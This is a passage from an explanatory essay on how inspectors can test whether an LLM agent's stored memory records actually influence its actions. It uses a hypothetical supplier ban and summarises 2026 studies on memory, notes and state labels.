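Even so, the finding complicates audits, because the short summaries that are easiest to read may have the least effect on what the agent does. An inspector who read "look up the exact name" in the store would probably report that the agent checks names. If the agent does equally well when that entry is replaced with a remark about art, the report has little support. The long histories may be better evidence of what the agent will do, though few inspectors would want to read them.

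One response is to let the agent check a lesson against the run it came from. Lee and colleagues' system links each lesson to its run, and the agent can open that run when the lesson is unclear or conflicts with another. An inspector could follow the same links. Adding these links to the same lessons raised the average score across eight test suites from 87.0 to 90.2.

Another response is to let agents decide during their reasoning when to consult past experience, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*. Agents did better this way than when the software supplied the experience once at the start or at every step. They did worse when the experience was removed at the moments they had chosen, and supplying it at random moments did not help as much. An edit to a record may therefore have no effect because the agent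 had no use for the record at that point.

### Facts that only the record contains

The ban on Norden is short, but unlike general advice, it is something no model could guess. *SkillCenter* (2026) tested how much this difference matters. Four models attempted tasks with no added text, with written skills found by keyword search, and with irrelevant skills of the same length. On ordinary programming and data tasks, the retrieved skills never did better than the irrelevant ones. The models already knew how to do this work. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 87% with no added text to 83% with the retrieved skills and 84% with the irrelevant ones.

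Other tasks depended on invented rules, such as an unusual way of computing a checksum. The models solved none of these tasks without the rule and between 72% and 100% with it. They still solved none when given irrelevant text of the same length, so the improvement came from the content of the record. The models gave single answers rather than carrying out long tasks with tools, but the results suggest that an agent can depend heavily on a short record if it needs the information.

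An agent can still fail to act on a fact it needs, even after retrieving it from memory. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, had agents handle refunds, software settings and appointments using details that users had given in earlier sessions. Software confirmed that these details appeared nowhere else, and agents without memory scored zero. In one set of tests, the user had later changed a detail. The memory search returned the latest value in 55 cases, but the GPT-4.1 mini agent used it in only 30 of them. The search often returned the old value too, with nothing to show which was newer.

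### Erased notes on a simulated island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that written notes can guide an agent. The researchers put 13 agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task. Every hour for 30 hours, the software reset the island and cleared each agent's context. Each agent kept only its files, including one for general knowledge and one for past events.

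Afterwards, the researchers set the agents four goals, such as building as many five-block towers as possible within an hour. Agents with 30 hours of notes generally did better than identical agents with blank files, although the two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower. The researchers then chose three of the experienced agents, erased every mention of one idea from each agent's notes, and compared the edited and original versions over five runs per goal:

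| Agent | Erased idea | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock hard creates more cubes | Built two five-block towers on average instead of six |
| 7 | Placing blocks is an unreliable way to stack them, so throw them instead (false) | Improved its score for the tallest tower |
| 1 | A block thrown in mid-jump goes higher | Took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest point |

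Agent 2's result closely matches its notes. Twelve cubes are only enough for two towers of five, so an agent that doesn't know how to make more cubes can't build a third. Agent 7's notes contained a false belief that an inspector could have read, and removing it improved the agent's building. Removing Agent 1's note had mixed effects. The agent became much slower at throwing a block onto the peak but got more objects there when any method was allowed, probably because it went back to carrying them up.

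These notes were condensed too, so condensing a memory doesn't by itself make an agent ignore it. Unlike the lessons that Zhao and colleagues edited, these notes contained specific facts about a world the model had never seen, and the goals depended on those facts. Cloos and colleagues also erased every mention of an idea, so the agent had no second copy to fall back on.

The evidence is still limited. The researchers picked the three agents, and they did not erase unrelated passages of similar length for comparison. With five runs in each condition, their statistical test reaches significance only if the two sets of scores barely overlap, so it would have missed moderate effects on the other goals.

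### Explicit state labels

A firm might require an agent to label a record's status before acting on it, hoping to make the record's influence visible. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, tested whether such labels improve decisions. They gave a model a user's stored history and a new request, and the model had to choose whether to use a memory, ignore it, update it or ask the user. In some versions, it first had to label the memory as active, stale or irrelevant, superseded, or underspecified.

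The test had 160 cases in 40 groups of four. The request was the same throughout a group, and only the history changed, so that each of the four choices was right once. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| The model has to state a label | +0.6 (p = 0.81) | +3.3 (p = 0.07) |
| The prompt defines the four labels but doesn't ask for one | +9.2 | +5.0 |
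| The prompt supplies the correct label | +7.3 | +11.9 |

Neither gain from having the model state a label is statistically significant. The gains from supplying the correct label are significant, but they show little about how the model decides, because each label goes with exactly one right choice. A memory labelled "stale or irrelevant" is always one to ignore, so the label is nearly the answer. A model could improve by using that hint even if the labels it writes for itself don't control its choices. The gain from defining the labels has the same problem, since the definitions may also hint at the answers.

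The researchers built the 160 matched cases because a model could have done well on an earlier set of 480 without understanding the memories. A simple program that looked only at the words in each earlier case chose correctly about 90% of the time. Including labels in the prompt had seemed to produce large gains on that earlier set. The researchers tested only the choice among four options, not what an agent would do next.

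In the Norden case, if the agent writes "active ban" beside the record and then waits, the label and the decision may both come from one instruction in the prompt. If the inspector changed the label to "expired" and the agent placed an order, that would show only that the agent follows labels, so the inspector has to change the record that the label is supposed to describe.

### A test of the Norden ban

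Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, provides a template. For each memory, a model answers a question without the memory, with it, and with an altered version of it. If s is the score of an answer, then

utility = s_with − s_without

stability = s_with − s_altered

The method keeps a memory only if its utility is positive and its stability is at least zero. Calculating these scores requires a known correct answer. The inspector wants to know what the agent does, whether or not it is correct, and can count orders instead.

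The test could go as follows:

1. Restore the agent's saved context from just before the order of 28 April and connect it to a simulated ordering tool.
2. Remove other copies of the ban, such as a line in a summary of suppliers.
3. Make Norden the cheapest supplier that can deliver in time. Otherwise the agent might avoid it in every version.
4. Put one of four versions of the record into the context, with the other records unchanged.
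5. Run each version 50 times and count the runs in which the agent orders from Norden.

| Version | Text of the record |
|---|---|
| Original | Do not order from Norden until its safety certificate is renewed |
| Negated | You may order from Norden before its safety certificate is renewed |
| Irrelevant | Do not use the loading bay until its damaged floor is repaired |
| Deleted | None |

The inspector should put the record into the context directly. If the inspector deleted it from the store instead, the agent's search would return the next record in its ranking, and that record might affect the order too. A second round with the normal search, and with new vectors for the edited texts, would then show whether the agent finds the record on its own.

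Say that the agent orders from Norden in 4 of 50 runs with the original record and in 38 of 50 with the irrelevant one. The difference is 76% − 8% = 68 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 50) ≈ 0.14

so the ban's content prevents orders in roughly 54 to 82% of runs. If the agent orders in 39 of 50 runs with no record at all, the difference from the irrelevant record is two points, with a margin of about 16. To measure any difference to within five points, the inspector might need as many as 770 runs of each version.

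A single run of each version would reveal almost nothing, because an agent's behavior varies between runs even when nothing is changed. When Lee and colleagues reran an agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved. Mishra and Mishra ran one test of a memory system three times and got success rates of 45%, 90% and 75%.

The inspector would also learn little about other afternoons from fifty runs of the same one. The inspector could instead use ten situations with different prices and stock levels, run each version five times per situation, and compare the versions within each situation. The margin of error above would then need adjusting, because runs of the same situation tend to have similar results.

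### Possible outcomes

The table gives invented shares of runs in which the agent orders from Norden:

| Original | Negated | Irrelevant | Deleted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 86% | 76% | 78% | The ban guides the agent |
| 76% | 78% | 77% | 75% | The agent doesn't act on the record |
| 9% | 8% | 10% | 77% | Any record in that place makes the agent cautious |
| 8% | 10% | 76% | 78% | The agent reacts to the subject but not to the permission |
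| 8% | 9% | 8% | 7% | The agent avoids Norden anyway |
| 8% | 74% | 9% | 8% | The agent avoids Norden anyway but would defer to the record |

If the ban guides the agent, the inspector can use the record to predict its orders in situations like those tested. The agent still breaks the ban in 8% of runs, so a firm that can't accept any such orders needs code that blocks them.

If the agent doesn't act on the record, the inspector should read its reasoning, because it may have understood the ban and rejected it. In Mishra and Mishra's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, the model sometimes quoted the refund amount it remembered but declined to pay it. It objected that the updated amount could be traced only to its own messages confirming the user's claim, and that the payment needed a supervisor's approval. The purchasing agent might likewise doubt that a note with no named author came from the manager.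 If so, adding the source to the record might be enough to make the agent obey it.

When any record makes the agent cautious, the content of the ban has no measurable effect. This resembles the ReasoningBank result, where symbols worked about as well as lessons. Without testing the irrelevant version, the inspector would see orders rise from 9% to 77% after deleting the ban and wrongly conclude that its content had kept orders low.

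A low figure for both the original and the negated record may simply mean that the agent is careful, since the negated record gives permission but still shows that Norden has no current certificate. To test the belief separately from the permission, the inspector can state the firm's rule in the prompt ("Order only from suppliers with a valid certificate") and change the record between "Norden's certificate has lapsed" and "Norden's certificate is valid". The record then supplies only a fact, and the agent has to apply the rule to it.

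The last two rows of the table cover an agent that already knew about the certificate, perhaps from a message still in its context, or had some other reason to avoid Norden. Deleting the ban doesn't change what the agent does in either row, so an inspector who tested only deletion would conclude that the record has no influence. The rows differ when the record is negated to permit orders. In one row, the agent still avoids Norden, so lifting the ban in the store would not make it resume buying. In the other, the agent follows the record over whatever else it knows, so a false entry could lead it to order from an unsafe supplier.

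If an agent avoids Norden even without a recorded ban, the inspector can repeat the test with an invented supplier that appears nowhere else, to see whether the agent can follow such a ban. As a check, the inspector also runs the test with no ban on record, when the agent should order freely. If the agent stops ordering when the ban is present, it can follow bans of this kind and didn't need the one on Norden.

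None of the four versions tests whether the agent would end the ban at the right time. To test that, the inspector keeps the original record and changes the situation. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, use this approach to detect memories that no longer fit. They hold a memory fixed, vary the question and measure how the model's internal states shift, because the model's answers alone often failed to reveal the problem.

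For Norden, counting orders may be enough. The inspector can show the agent a valid new certificate in another 50 runs, as with a translated latent memory. If the agent orders in most of those runs, it is following the whole sentence. If it still refuses, it is acting as though the record contained only "Do not order from Norden".
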